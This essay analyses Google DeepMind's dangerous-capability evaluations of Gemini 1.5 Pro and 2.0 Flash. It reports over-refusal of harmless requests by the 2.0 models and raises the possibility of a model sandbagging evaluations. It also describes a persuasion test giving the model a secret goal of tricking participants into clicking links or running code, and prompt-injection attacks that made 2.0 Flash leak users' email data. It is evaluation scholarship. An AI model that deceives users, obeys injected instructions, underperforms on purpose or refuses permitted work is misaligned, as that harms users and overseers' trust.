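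Google described the results on most of these sets as close to chance, for Gemma 2 and for earlier models. Mowshowitz again reported nothing worrisome, and the scores give no reason to disagree, but they are weak evidence of safety. Gemma 2, which Google called much less capable than 1.5 Pro at hacking, beat it on PrimeVul (63%) and on the set where both did best (72%). If a model that is clearly worse at hacking can score higher, the questions probably don't measure the skill an attacker needs. An attacker has to search a large program for a flaw and then work out how to use it, while the questions provide a short piece of code and a list of answers.

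### Knowledge of CBRN weapons

*Gemma 2*, published a month after the expanded report on Gemini 1.5, describes how Google tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and the set-up for 1.5 Pro was probably the same or similar. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google wrote its own multiple-choice questions and kept them private. For chemical risks, it used questions about chemical hazards developed by three outside researchers, Macknight, Aung and Gomes. *Gemma 2* gives no CBRN score for 1.5 Pro and says only that the Gemma models' knowledge was low. Mowshowitz's account of the 1.5 report says Google found nothing worrisome but gives no figure.

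Multiple-choice questions are cheap, quick to mark and easy to repeat on each new model. A low score is also fairly informative, because a model that doesn't know the basic facts is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. A high score would be harder to interpret. Many people who know facts about pathogens could not produce one, and a model may be good at recalling facts but bad at finding out why an experiment has failed. Phuong mentioned an OpenAI study that measured more directly how much a model adds to what people can already do. Two groups planned a biological attack, one of them with access to a language model, and experts judged that group's plans to be slightly better. Google also worded its threshold for amateurs and biological threats in terms of how much a model adds.

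### Persuasion

Google ran four persuasion tests on people it recruited through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in research. Each test covered a different way of influencing someone.

In Charm Offensive, a participant and the model played two friends catching up after a long time. The participant then rated the model on statements such as "I felt a personal connection with the chatbot". In Hidden Agenda, researchers told participants that the chatbot would help them learn new things, but gave the model a secret goal of getting them to click a suspicious link, look up the email address of a paper's first author, or run disguised code in a browser. In Money Talks, which had no secret goal, participants learned that they would receive a £20 bonus and could give part of it to charity, and the model tried to persuade them to give as much as possible. In Web of Lies, the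 model discussed simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. It argued for the correct answer in half of the conversations and the wrong one in the rest, and researchers measured how much the participant's belief changed.

| Test | Measure | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charm Offensive | Felt a personal connection | 69% | 82% |
| Charm Offensive | Found the model funny | 38% | 69% |
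| Charm Offensive | Found the model trustworthy | 63% | 69% |
| Hidden Agenda | Clicked the link | 18% | 36% |
| Hidden Agenda | Found the email address | 18% | 12% |
| Hidden Agenda | Ran the code | 14% | 17% |
| Money Talks | Average donation | £3.15 ± £0.99 | £3.45 ± £1.04 |
| Web of Lies | Shift towards the correct answer | 21% ± 5% | 20% ± 5% |
| Web of Lies | Shift towards the wrong answer | 1% ± 4% | 3% ± 5% |

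According to *Gemma 2*, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Ultra on all seven Charm Offensive questions, by as much as 31 percentage points on being funny. It also raised slightly more money than Ultra and did better on two of the three Hidden Agenda goals. The two models were level on Web of Lies, within the margins of error. Mowshowitz also described solid progress on Charm Offensive, but reported scores below Ultra's on the other three tests. Google's table is easy to misread because it shows movement towards the wrong answer as a negative number, so the model that lies more persuasively gets the lower score. Google may also have changed some figures between May and June.

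Either way, there is little sign of a change outside Charm Offensive. The Money Talks average was 84p more than the £2.61 offered by people who had not talked to a chatbot, and Google found no significant difference between any of its models and that baseline. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older and weaker model, had the highest average, £4.10. It also got the most people to click the link (43%), which fits the earlier finding that repeating the request works. Google thought that people complied partly because they trusted a study on Prolific, so the same messages from a stranger might have had less effect.

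Web of Lies is the only one of the four tests with a score for human persuaders. Both they and 1.5 Pro moved people towards the correct answer by 20%. Human persuaders moved people towards the wrong answer by 23%, while the model moved them by 3%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Humans were therefore much better than the model at lying about simple facts in a short conversation.

Mowshowitz was curious why the model had not shown more ability, and thought that Charm Offensive measured something very close to general ability. That seems right, since a model that writes better conversation will seem funnier and a better listener. It is harder to say what charm adds to the danger. Google called rapport a key part of persuasion, but although people liked the model much more than Ultra, it did not clearly persuade more of them to do anything.

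### The trend and Google's conclusion

Phuong estimated that 1.5 Pro, which followed Ultra by only two or three months, scored 20% higher on most of the tests and 10% higher on some persuasion measures. The share of milestones passed rose from 36% to 56%, which fits this estimate. The hacking scores rose by more than the estimate on one set and by less on the others, and the vulnerability scores did not rise overall.

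The team then tried to raise the scores through elicitation, which means getting better results from existing models. Within a few weeks, the scores had risen by roughly another 30%, more than they had improved from one model to the next. This suggests that the earlier scores had understated what Google's models could do by a good margin. Phuong concluded that Google needed harder tests and clear thresholds for action because the trend was "really steep".

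Three months later, leaders of Google DeepMind's safety research were more confident. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote that they considered the Gemini 1.5 evaluations "sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence". They were answering critics who complained that the Framework contained no commitments, and they argued that what matters is whether the company does the work. They judged extreme risk in general and did not go through the Framework's CCLs one by one.

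The low scores on complete tasks are the best support for that verdict. A model that can't install a Bitcoin wallet unaided is far from being able to run copies of itself on rented hardware, and a 30% improvement would not have changed that. The verdict has weaker support for CBRN risks, where a person would do the practical work and the model would only have to supply what the person lacked.

### Outside testers

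Google also paid independent groups from universities, civil society and business to test the model. It chose them for their expertise in areas such as cybersecurity, CBRN risks and effects on society. The groups had access to a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks. This access was "black-box", meaning they could send the model inputs and read its replies, through a chat window or their own programs, but could not look inside it. They could turn Google's safety filters down or off.

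Each group designed its own methods. Some tried to provoke bad behaviour by hand and described what they saw, while others built automated tests and reported numbers. Some worked full time and others one to three days a week. They met Google's staff regularly to present their work and get feedback on what to test next.

The outside groups wrote their own reports, and Google then rated the severity of each finding. According to Mowshowitz, the CBRN testers found nothing important. The cybersecurity testers found only marginal gains in ability. There were also complaints about how the model represented different social groups. The results agree with Google's internal tests, which is somewhat reassuring because the outside groups chose their own methods. But "marginal" is a judgement of severity, and Google was judging its own product.

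The outside findings are also limited because the testers used the February version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said in May that the current version was substantially better, so most people came to use a stronger model than the one tested. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company that continuously improves its models has to decide when an old test result no longer applies.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had pointed out the commitments missing from the Framework, thought this kind of testing was rarer and shallower than many people believed. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, he argued that the leading companies gave outside specialists little or no chance to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. His first version left out the external testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro. He corrected the post after Phuong pointed out the error, and thanked her in a footnote.

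In the correction, he wrote that Google DeepMind had shared both Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups, apparently including the UK's AI Safety Institute, and had published high-level results for 1.5 Pro. He knew of no other recent case of a company giving an evaluator access before release. He still called the access minimal because the outside groups received a model that had already been through safety training, and Google did not let them fine-tune it.

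Filters are separate programs that block certain inputs or replies, so turning them off does not undo the model's safety training. Even with the filters off, a tester who gets a poor answer about a pathogen may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it. Stein-Perlman therefore wanted testers to have somewhat deeper access than ordinary users will get, including a version without safety training. If testers still can't bring out a dangerous ability, users are less likely to do so. He thought testers needed even deeper access to assess the risk of someone stealing the weights, because a thief can retrain the model.

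He also distinguished red-teaming from full evaluation. In red-teaming, he said, several experts each spend about ten hours trying to get a model to do something dangerous. An outside evaluation uses a set of standard tests that specialists may have spent 10,000 hours developing. Google's programme falls between the two. A person working full time for four weeks would have put in about 160 hours, and some groups built automated tests, but they had to develop them during the testing period or bring ones they already had.

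There is a case against relying on outsiders. An employee of one of the companies told a reader of the post that external evaluators are very slow and that the company's own staff are far better at bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic had said that working with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, took significant scientific and engineering support. Stein-Perlman granted that deep access might be hard to provide but could not see why basic access would be.

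The 30% gain that Google DeepMind's team made in a few weeks gives some support to the employee's answer, since people who know a model well can evidently get much more out of it. But it is also a reason not to treat the outside findings on Gemini 1.5 Pro as a strong check. If Google's own specialists initially missed that much, outside testers with a few weeks, an early version and no permission to fine-tune it could easily have missed more.

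## What the Gemini 1.5 results could show about the Framework's thresholds

A low score on a dangerous capability evaluation doesn't by itself show that a model is below a CCL. Google had also run the Gemini 1.5 tests before it published the CCLs. To get from the scores to the conclusion that Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached no CCL, a reader needs five premises:

1. The test measures the ability that the CCL describes.
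2. Elicitation was adequate, so the score is close to the best the model could do.
3. The score is below the alert threshold.
4. The safety buffer is large enough to last until the next round of tests.
5. The version that Google tested represents the version that people use.

Without the premise about the buffer, the other four support only a conclusion about the present, that the model is now below the CCL.

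Barnett and Thiergart (2024) drew up a similar list for evaluations in general in *Declare and Justify*. They add the assumption that the developer has thought of every important way a model could cause harm. They argue that regulators should make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and that outside experts should review the justifications. If a developer can't justify them, the results show only how the model did on the tests.

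### Which tests match which thresholds

The table sets the seven CCLs beside the tests that appear in published accounts of the 1.5 report.

| CCL | Tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy level 1 | Ten self-proliferation tasks | Good |
| Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Multiple-choice questions on CBRN knowledge | Partial: tests what the model knows, not how much it helps a person |
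| Bio expert enablement level 1 | The same questions | Weak: the threshold concerns new threats |
| Cyber autonomy level 1 | Capture-the-flag challenges and questions about vulnerable code | Partial: covers some steps of an attack |
| Cyber enablement level 1 | The same challenges and questions | Weak: no amateur took part |
| Machine learning R&D level 1 | No named test | None |
| Machine learning R&D level 2 | No named test | Indirect: some self-proliferation tasks involve machine learning |
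| (no CCL) | Four persuasion tests | Not applicable |

Barnett and Thiergart say that an easier task can stand in for a dangerous one only if a model that fails the easier task cannot do the dangerous one. Failing the easier task is then evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, even if passing it would prove little. This inference would not hold if the model could cause the same harm in an unexpected way that didn't depend on being able to do the easier task.

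The self-proliferation tasks come closest to meeting this condition. No single task is necessary; an agent could, for example, pay for computers without a Bitcoin wallet. But a model that fails all ten probably couldn't acquire money, rent hardware and maintain copies of itself on that hardware.

The partial scores on these tasks are less reliable. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested Google DeepMind's two methods for estimating how close a model is to success. They gave OpenAI models ten multi-step tasks, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. The milestone estimate was badly off for one task when they counted a run as successful only if the agent had passed every milestone in order. When they instead counted any run with the right final answer, the true success rate fell outside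 the estimate's 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks. The estimates were consistently too low because the agents had found routes that the milestones did not cover.

The measure of expert help was less accurate. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, the expert goes down a list of the model's proposals, sorted by how likely the model was to make them, and choosing number *i* adds log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits. The eighth proposal adds about 6.2 bits, more than the three bits of a plain choice among eight. Even the top proposal adds one bit, so a task with 20 steps totals 20 bits when the top proposal is right every time. That translates into a success rate of about one in a million, although the model might finish the task nearly every time. The drop in bits from Ultra to 1.5 Pro is therefore a sign of progress, but neither total gives a usable probability of success. The result that 1.5 Pro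 completed no task from start to finish doesn't depend on either method.

Google later wrote in its Gemini 2.5 report that poor performance on its hacking challenges rules out the ability to automate attacks fully. It considered the challenges irrelevant to its threshold for helping human attackers, because a model might speed up parts of an attack that they don't cover. The same objection applies to cyber enablement level 1, the 2024 threshold for helping amateurs. A human uplift experiment, in which people attempt a task with the model's help, would have been a more direct test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, lists such experiments alongside automated tests.

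The CBRN questions have a similar limitation. Google later described the knowledge they test as necessary but not sufficient for helping someone cause severe harm. A low score would therefore suggest that 1.5 Pro was below the two bio thresholds, but a high score would not show that it had reached them. Neither Mowshowitz nor *Gemma 2* gives its score. By November 2025, Google had also asked experts to try to get useful help from its models and considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices. Google DeepMind acknowledged then that tests of a model are often "highly uncertain proxies" for actual harm, especially where the work takes practical skill.

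The machine learning tasks in the self-proliferation set give some evidence about the R&D thresholds. A model that can't complete a task such as implementing a research paper can't automate a whole laboratory, as level 2 requires. Level 1 is about speeding up research, which such a model might still do by helping human researchers with many small jobs.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of completing a task on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails *n* runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that *n* failures leave open at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

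*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model that fails all ten runs of a test could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A model that succeeds on 5% of runs has a 60% chance of failing ten in a row, but an attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

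The 26% limit applies to ten runs at one task, so it can't be read off Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of zero out of ten on self-proliferation, which covers ten different tasks. The limit for that score depends on how many full runs the model had at each task. If it had ten, its success rate on any single task could still be as high as 26%, but its average over all ten tasks could be no more than about 3%. The limit for the zero out of 13 on the hardest hacking challenges also depends on the number of attempts at each one. In the tests behind its 2.5 report, Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts at each hacking challenge, so the limit for an unsolved challenge ranged from 45% with 5 attempts to 9.5% with 30.

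Milestones can greatly lower the upper limit on an agent's estimated chance of completing a task. The Gemini 1.0 models had failed ten runs at each of four milestones in the paper-implementation task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used a Bayesian calculation to set an upper limit, at the 97.5% level, of less than one in 2,700 for a complete run. Ten failed runs at the whole task would have given a limit of about 31% at the same level. The limit is lower with milestones because the calculation assumes that an agent must pass all four, so it multiplies the small chances of passing each one.

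The method is therefore most reassuring about weak models. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone in two of the ten tasks, so the milestone results give much less reason to put its chance of completing those two near zero. For them, a near-zero estimate has to rely mainly on the model's failures in full runs.

All these limits also assume that the runs are independent. If a fault in the agent's software stops it from opening a web page, ten failures caused by that fault provide little more evidence than one. The testers would have to fix the set-up, because more runs with the same fault would not help.

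### Whether the testers got the most out of the model

Phuong reported a 30% gain from a few weeks of extra elicitation, which is direct evidence that the first scores were too low. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI*, testers aiming for the highest standard should improve prompts, fine-tuning and agent software over several rounds, ideally until no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. The original tests of 1.5 Pro evidently did not meet that standard.

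A lower standard of elicitation may be enough for some thresholds. The same document allows limited elicitation where the people who might misuse a model are not very skilled, because they would not get the most out of it either. That reasoning would apply to the two CCLs about amateurs, but less to the bio threshold for experts or to autonomy level 1, where Google had well-equipped bad actors in mind.

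Barnett and Thiergart thought that developers could justify this premise for misuse if testers had more access than the public, such as a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune. They saw no way to justify it for models acting on their own, partly because a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. That is unlikely for 1.5 Pro. A model would need to understand its own situation to hide an ability strategically, and a year later the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed most of Google's tests of that understanding.

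### Unpublished alert thresholds

Google did not publish any alert thresholds, so outsiders could not check whether 1.5 Pro scored below them, and it is unclear whether Google had set any. In version 1.0 of the Framework, Google wrote that it "will define" the early warning evaluations and their pass conditions.

Guessing the alert thresholds from the scores can go badly wrong, as a later case shows. In 2025 Google ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take human experts hours. The model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human ones. These high scores did not reach the alert threshold, which Google had set above human performance because it expected AI systems to catch up with people first on short, self-contained problems. That reasoning is sensible, but no outsider could have worked out the threshold from the scores.

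The same uncertainty applies to 1.5 Pro's 82% on InterCode-CTF. Google later rated that set as easy (college student level), its in-house set as medium (graduate student level), and the Hack The Box set, where 1.5 Pro solved nothing, as hard (experienced professional level). By those ratings, the 82% was probably no cause for alarm. But when a Gemini model reached an alert threshold for helping human attackers in 2025, Google was also using a newer set of 48 challenges on particular attack skills, created to cover more of a real attack. The 2024 tests lacked those challenges, so they might not have shown it if 1.5 Pro had reached an equivalent threshold.

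### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly, an assumption Google calls approximate continuity. Barnett and Thiergart did not think anyone could robustly justify this assumption, because nobody can predict how far apart a warning sign and the dangerous ability will be. The two might appear together if they depend on the same underlying skill. A developer also has to track everything that improves its models, including better data and training methods.

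A similar problem came up in 2025. After testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google concluded that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach any CCL, except possibly the one for helping with cyberattacks. It then tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning. That model reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. Further analysis showed that it had not. The forecast held, but Google had much less warning than a comfortable buffer should provide. Longer reasoning can improve a model without much additional training, so a buffer that Google measures in training computation may not account for it.

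The three-month interval would have put the next tests of 1.5 Pro in about August 2024. In *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, Mowshowitz thought this interval was reasonable for now. However, Google was still piloting the Framework.

### Which models the results describe

Google chose to test only text, which matters for some dangerous tasks. A novice in a laboratory could photograph a failed experiment instead of describing it, and an agent that can see a screen may find websites easier to use. The questions about vulnerable code also used only short pieces of code, so they didn't test the model's ability to handle very long inputs.

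Google's description of the tests, as Mowshowitz quotes it, names Gemini 1.5 Pro but not Gemini 1.5 Flash. One can argue that results for the stronger model also cover the weaker one, because Google made Flash by distilling 1.5 Pro. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, put Flash at about the level of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had already tested. The argument is good when applied to hacking and self-proliferation, where the stronger Gemini model did better. It is weaker for persuasion, where Gemini 1.0 Pro often beat Ultra. A cheap model also lets an attacker afford more attempts, which matters when the success rate is low but not zero.

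The argument doesn't extend to later versions of 1.5 Pro, which may be stronger than the one tested. Mowshowitz warned that Google improves its models "incrementally and silently", and he quoted the operators of a public ranking who found the May version of 1.5 Pro significantly stronger than the April one. The older version did better on audio, however. After each update, a reader needs either new tests or evidence that the update changed little.

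Google DeepMind provided evidence of this kind for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It had run the full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version, so it compared the final version's general abilities with the earlier one's and found no material change. It then ran a few more CBRN tests on the final version as a precaution.

### The case that coarse tests were enough

Google's best defence is that Gemini 1.5 Pro was so far below the thresholds that none of these weaknesses mattered. Even a crude test can show that a model is nowhere near a distant threshold. Mowshowitz took this view. He considered 1.5 Pro a "4-level model", meaning roughly as capable as GPT-4, and several such models were already in public use and nothing alarming had happened. He therefore judged the testing robust and was happy with what Google had done. He also thought the Framework was aimed at abilities far beyond anything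 Google expected within a year.

He was less satisfied with the reporting. Going through Google's outline of its safety process, he asked "Where are the results?" after the steps for red-teaming, outside evaluation and assurance evaluation. Later parts of the 1.5 report included some results, and his own account has findings from the outside and assurance evaluations. Most of the findings he relays are general, though, and he gives few figures.

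The zero-success calculation also supports the defence for autonomy level 1. Suppose 1.5 Pro could complete each of the ten tasks 26% of the time. To spread on its own, it would have to complete several such tasks in a row. If each success were independent, its chance of completing five in one attempt would be 0.26⁵, or roughly one in 850. An agent that kept its progress after each success would do better, but 26% is the most generous reading of the scores.

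The defence is strongest for the three thresholds that describe a model working without people: autonomy level 1, cyber autonomy level 1 and, less directly, machine learning R&D level 2. A model has to complete long jobs to reach any of these, and 1.5 Pro failed at much shorter ones. The other four thresholds are about how much a model helps people, who can correct its mistakes and do the parts it can't, so its failure to complete a job on its own is weak evidence of how much it helps. For those four, the case that 1.5 Pro was safe rested mostly on experience with similar models, the judgement of Google's staff and brief outside testing.

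Later results make it likely that the judgement was correct. In 2025 Google put the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro through harder tests and found that it had not reached any CCL. In the CBRN assessment, Google described abilities as rising from 1.5 Pro through 2.0 to 2.5 Pro, but still judged that no current Gemini model could consistently get a person through the key bottlenecks. If so, 1.5 Pro could not have done it either. This reasoning wasn't available in May 2024, and it doesn't settle all seven of the original thresholds, because by 2025 Google had dropped the separate ones for autonomy and for helping biological experts.

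Google published the thresholds only after the report, so it would be unfair to fault the company for leaving out a formal verdict on them. But Shah and colleagues later claimed to have ruled out extreme risk, and the published test results are not enough to support that claim for biological weapons or for help to human attackers.

### The 2025 format

The inference is much easier to follow in Google's Gemini 2.5 report. One table lists each risk area with the key results, the relevant CCL and a verdict on whether the model has reached it. Below the table, Google defines each CCL, explains the verdict and describes the limits of the tests. It also names the versions it tested. A reader who disagrees with a verdict can see which premise to dispute.

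Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro went further. It explained that if the company can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and adds protections as though the model had reached it. The company therefore needs evidence that a model is below the CCL before it can treat it as safe, whereas a plain "not reached" could be based on strong evidence or on little.

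The 2.5 table has that weakness. It lists the threshold on speeding up AI research as "CCL not reached", but in the text Google wrote "Likely no" and explained that it did not yet have dedicated tests for that CCL. Google had inferred the answer from the model's results on RE-Bench, and it did not publish the average score it used as the alert threshold.

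## The Gemini 2.0 Flash release and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, seven months after it published the Gemini 1.5 test results and about six months before the Gemini 2.5 report with its table of verdicts. Google gave no Framework verdict on 2.0 Flash, either at release or in the model card that followed in April 2025.

### The December announcement

The announcement of 11 December consists of a note by Pichai and a longer text by Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer. In a section on safety near the end, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that Google was working with trusted testers and outside experts and performing "extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations". They gave no results from this work.

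Google gave examples of its safety work. An internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Committee, had helped identify risks. Google was using Gemini 2.0 to help find weaknesses in its models and to write new tests and training data based on the findings. For Project Astra, a prototype assistant, staff were looking for ways to keep users from accidentally sharing sensitive information. For Project Mariner, a prototype that operates a web browser, they were training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read.

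None of these safety problems concerns whether the model could break into a network or help someone make a weapon. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu did not mention the Framework, a model card or a technical report.

The rest of the announcement gave readers good reason to want such results. Pichai called Gemini 2.0 "our most capable model yet" and presented it as a model for agents. One prototype, Mariner, had scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, and another, Jules, could plan and make changes to a developer's code. Gemini 1.5 Pro had failed several self-proliferation tasks that involve setting up accounts or services online, and a newer model that was good at using websites might have done better.

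In the Gemini 2.5 report, Google wrote that its programme for outside safety testing had covered only 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, because it reserves the programme for the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability. The outside experts mentioned in the announcement may have worked on the prototypes or advised Google in some other way, but Google released 2.0 Flash worldwide without the kind of outside testing it had arranged for 1.5 Pro.

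### General availability without a card

Google had further chances to publish results as it moved the model out of its experimental stage. On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind mentioned its Framework evaluations of Gemini 2.0 but gave no results. The next day, Google's post on the general release of 2.0 Flash included two short paragraphs on safety, neither of them about dangerous capabilities. The first describes a training method in which Gemini critiques its own replies, and the second describes automated attacks Google used to look for weaknesses, including prompt injection.

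That same month, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) described model cards and technical reports as regular company publications. Google said it published cards for its "most capable models and open models". It compared the cards to nutrition labels and said they should help developers building on a model and policy leaders assessing its safety. By then, developers could build finished products on 2.0 Flash, but they had no card for it.

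On the day 2.0 Flash became generally available, Google also released an experimental version of the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, so it could have argued that Flash was no longer one of its most capable models. But Google never published a card for 2.0 Pro. In a footnote to its list of model cards, Google DeepMind explains that it released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". The first card listed for the 2.0 generation is dated 10 April 2025 and describes Flash-Lite, the cheapest of the models.

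### The six-page card

Google published the 2.0 Flash model card on 15 April 2025, 125 days after the model's first release. The first two pages describe the model and how Google made it. 2.0 Flash could take in 1,048,576 tokens and write up to 8,192. It has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Google named the kinds of training data and the chips it used, but gave no figures for the model's size, the amount of data or the computation. Readers therefore still could not tell whether new tests were due under version 1.0 of the Framework.

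The third page is a table of results on 13 benchmarks, and 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro on ten of them. Outside mathematics, the largest gains were on college-level questions with images (71.7% against 65.9%) and on recalling facts without a search engine (29.9% against 24.9%). The two models scored almost the same on writing Python code (34.5% for 2.0 Flash and 34.2% for 1.5 Pro).

Google labelled the 2.0 Flash column "GA", for general availability, so the scores are for the updated version, not the experimental one the public had used since December. The Python benchmark also includes problems from 2025, so Google can't have produced that score before the December release.

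In the model card, Google recommended Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1.5 Pro users who wanted "slightly better quality" and faster replies, and pointed to improvements in function calling, which lets a model operate other software. Google listed only general limits, such as making things up and reasoning poorly about causes.

Safety takes up most of the last three pages. Google listed automated tests during training, attacks by specialist teams, automated attacks, assurance evaluations, Framework evaluations and reviews by its Responsibility and Safety Council. It reported scores for some of the automated tests and summarised the assurance evaluations in words. It said nothing more about the Framework evaluations, giving no scores, thresholds or verdict.

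The automated tests cover content policy and tone. Google compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, an updated version of 1.5 Pro. Two months later, it published a second comparison, with 1.5 Flash 002, in the Gemini 2.5 report.

| Measure | Change from 1.5 Pro 002 (April 2025 card) | Change from 1.5 Flash 002 (Gemini 2.5 report) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy violations, text | −1.0% | −12.7% |
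| Policy violations, multilingual | −1.0% | −7.8% |
| Policy violations, prompts with images | +1.5% | +5.2% |
| Tone of refusals | +1.5% | +1.5% |
| Following instructions | no change | −13.2% |

For the first three measures, a minus sign means an improvement. Google reported absolute changes in the card but left out the violation rates. A drop of one percentage point would be large if the rate had been 2% but trivial if it had been 30%. The two columns can't be combined, because Google changed both the text tests and the comparison model between them.

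In the card, Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it sometimes refused harmless requests, such as "Do I sound Italian?", and could come across as preachy when it refused. Google later confirmed in the 2.5 report that the 2.0 models had refused a wide variety of harmless requests.

But the 2.5 report also includes results that make the card's short list of limitations look incomplete. Google tested what happens when a model summarises a user's email and one message contains hidden instructions to send the user's private data to an attacker. It used three automated methods to write the hidden instructions. With the most effective one, 2.0 Flash leaked the data in 98.4% of 500 test scenarios, compared with 82.2% for 1.5 Flash. The other two methods worked less often on 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash, but still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Google had said in February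 that it was checking for such attacks, but the card has no results on them. Developers had been able to build email assistants on the model for months before these figures were published.

### Whether Google ran the tests, and what it found

Three claims about 2.0 Flash are separate: that Google ran the tests, that the model stayed below the thresholds, and that Google published the results. A reader might confuse them by taking the line about Framework evaluations to mean that Google had tested the model and found it safe. The common phrase "passed its safety tests" adds to the confusion, because a model that passes an early warning evaluation has shown the ability that Google is worried about.

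There is good evidence that Google ran the tests, even though their entry in the model card is empty. Google listed the evaluations in the card, Google DeepMind had already referred to them in February, and its researchers published some hacking scores for Gemini 2.0 in a March 2025 paper.

Google introduced the list as a description of work on "Gemini 2.0 models", so some of the tests may have been on 2.0 Pro and not on 2.0 Flash. It said the work took place "prior to release" but didn't specify which release. The card links to version 2.0 of the Framework, which Google published 55 days after releasing the experimental model to the public and one day before general availability. If Google finished testing before December, it must have used the older thresholds or a draft of the new ones. Which thresholds it used matters because the two versions of the Framework cover different risks.

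The card only indirectly supports the second claim, that the model stayed below the thresholds. The Responsibility and Safety Council approved the release, which it presumably would not have done if the Framework tests had produced alarming results. But the only test data Google said the council reviewed came from assurance evaluations, and the assurance results in the card are about content policy. Version 1.0 of the Framework also did not require Google to hold back every model that set off an alert.

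Better evidence came in June 2025, when Google found that the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any CCL. 2.0 Flash therefore very likely had not reached one either, at least among the CCLs then in the Framework. It is harder to determine whether 2.0 Flash had reached an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping human attackers, but its hacking scores were significantly higher than those of the 2.0 models, which suggests that 2.0 Flash had been below it. Nobody outside Google can confirm this without knowing the threshold.

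The third claim is false as far as the card is concerned. Outsiders could make a reasonable guess at the verdict six months after the first release, but they had much less information in December and even in April.

### The reports that Google promised

Google had promised in the card to publish one technical report per model family and dangerous capability reports "at regular cadences".

Google never published a technical report on Gemini 2.0 alone. It covered 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite in the Gemini 2.5 report, which grouped both generations into a "Gemini 2.X model family" and called the 2.0 models "earlier". Some of its data dates from 16 June 2025, so Google probably published the report in the second half of June. In the model card, Google had written of "the Gemini 2.0 family of models", and a reader in April would have expected a report on that family. Google technically kept its promise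 by including the 2.0 models in a report on a broader family.

The change may have come about because 2.0 Pro, the strongest model of its generation, stayed experimental until newer models replaced it. A Google spokesperson told Fortune in April 2025 that the company would publish the Gemini 2.5 technical report when it made the final version of the 2.5 Pro model family fully available. If Google applied the same rule to Gemini 2.0, the report never came due. This would be a weakness in the rule, since 2.0 Flash was in general use.

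The 2.5 report also contains Google's next full set of dangerous capability results, published about 13 months after those for Gemini 1.5, but its table of verdicts covers only 2.5 Pro. The report's CBRN finding applied to every current Gemini model, so it covers 2.0 Flash. Google published no equivalent statement about the 2.0 models for the other risk areas.

Google never gave an interval for its "regular cadences", so outsiders can't tell when a report is late. It published a separate Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and has published others since. These reports accompany particular models rather than follow a calendar, which is arguably more useful, because people want the results when they start using a model. Google soon dropped the promise from its model cards. In the 2.5 Flash card of June 2025, Google (2025) sent readers to the technical report for further details,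 and the Gemini 3 Flash card six months later has no promise of future reports.

### When a stronger model's results are enough

Google does not need to repeat every test on every model, because results for a stronger model can often cover a weaker one, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) makes this argument in one paragraph. Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached no CCL. Because Gemini 3 Flash was less capable, Google judged it unlikely to reach one, wrote that "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro", and considered 3 Flash acceptable to deploy.

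This is a sensible way to save effort, and outsiders could check much of it because the Gemini 3 Pro report had come out the month before. A critic could still question whether 3 Flash was weaker in every way that mattered, including persuasion, which the Framework covered by then, but that assumption is at least clear enough to challenge.

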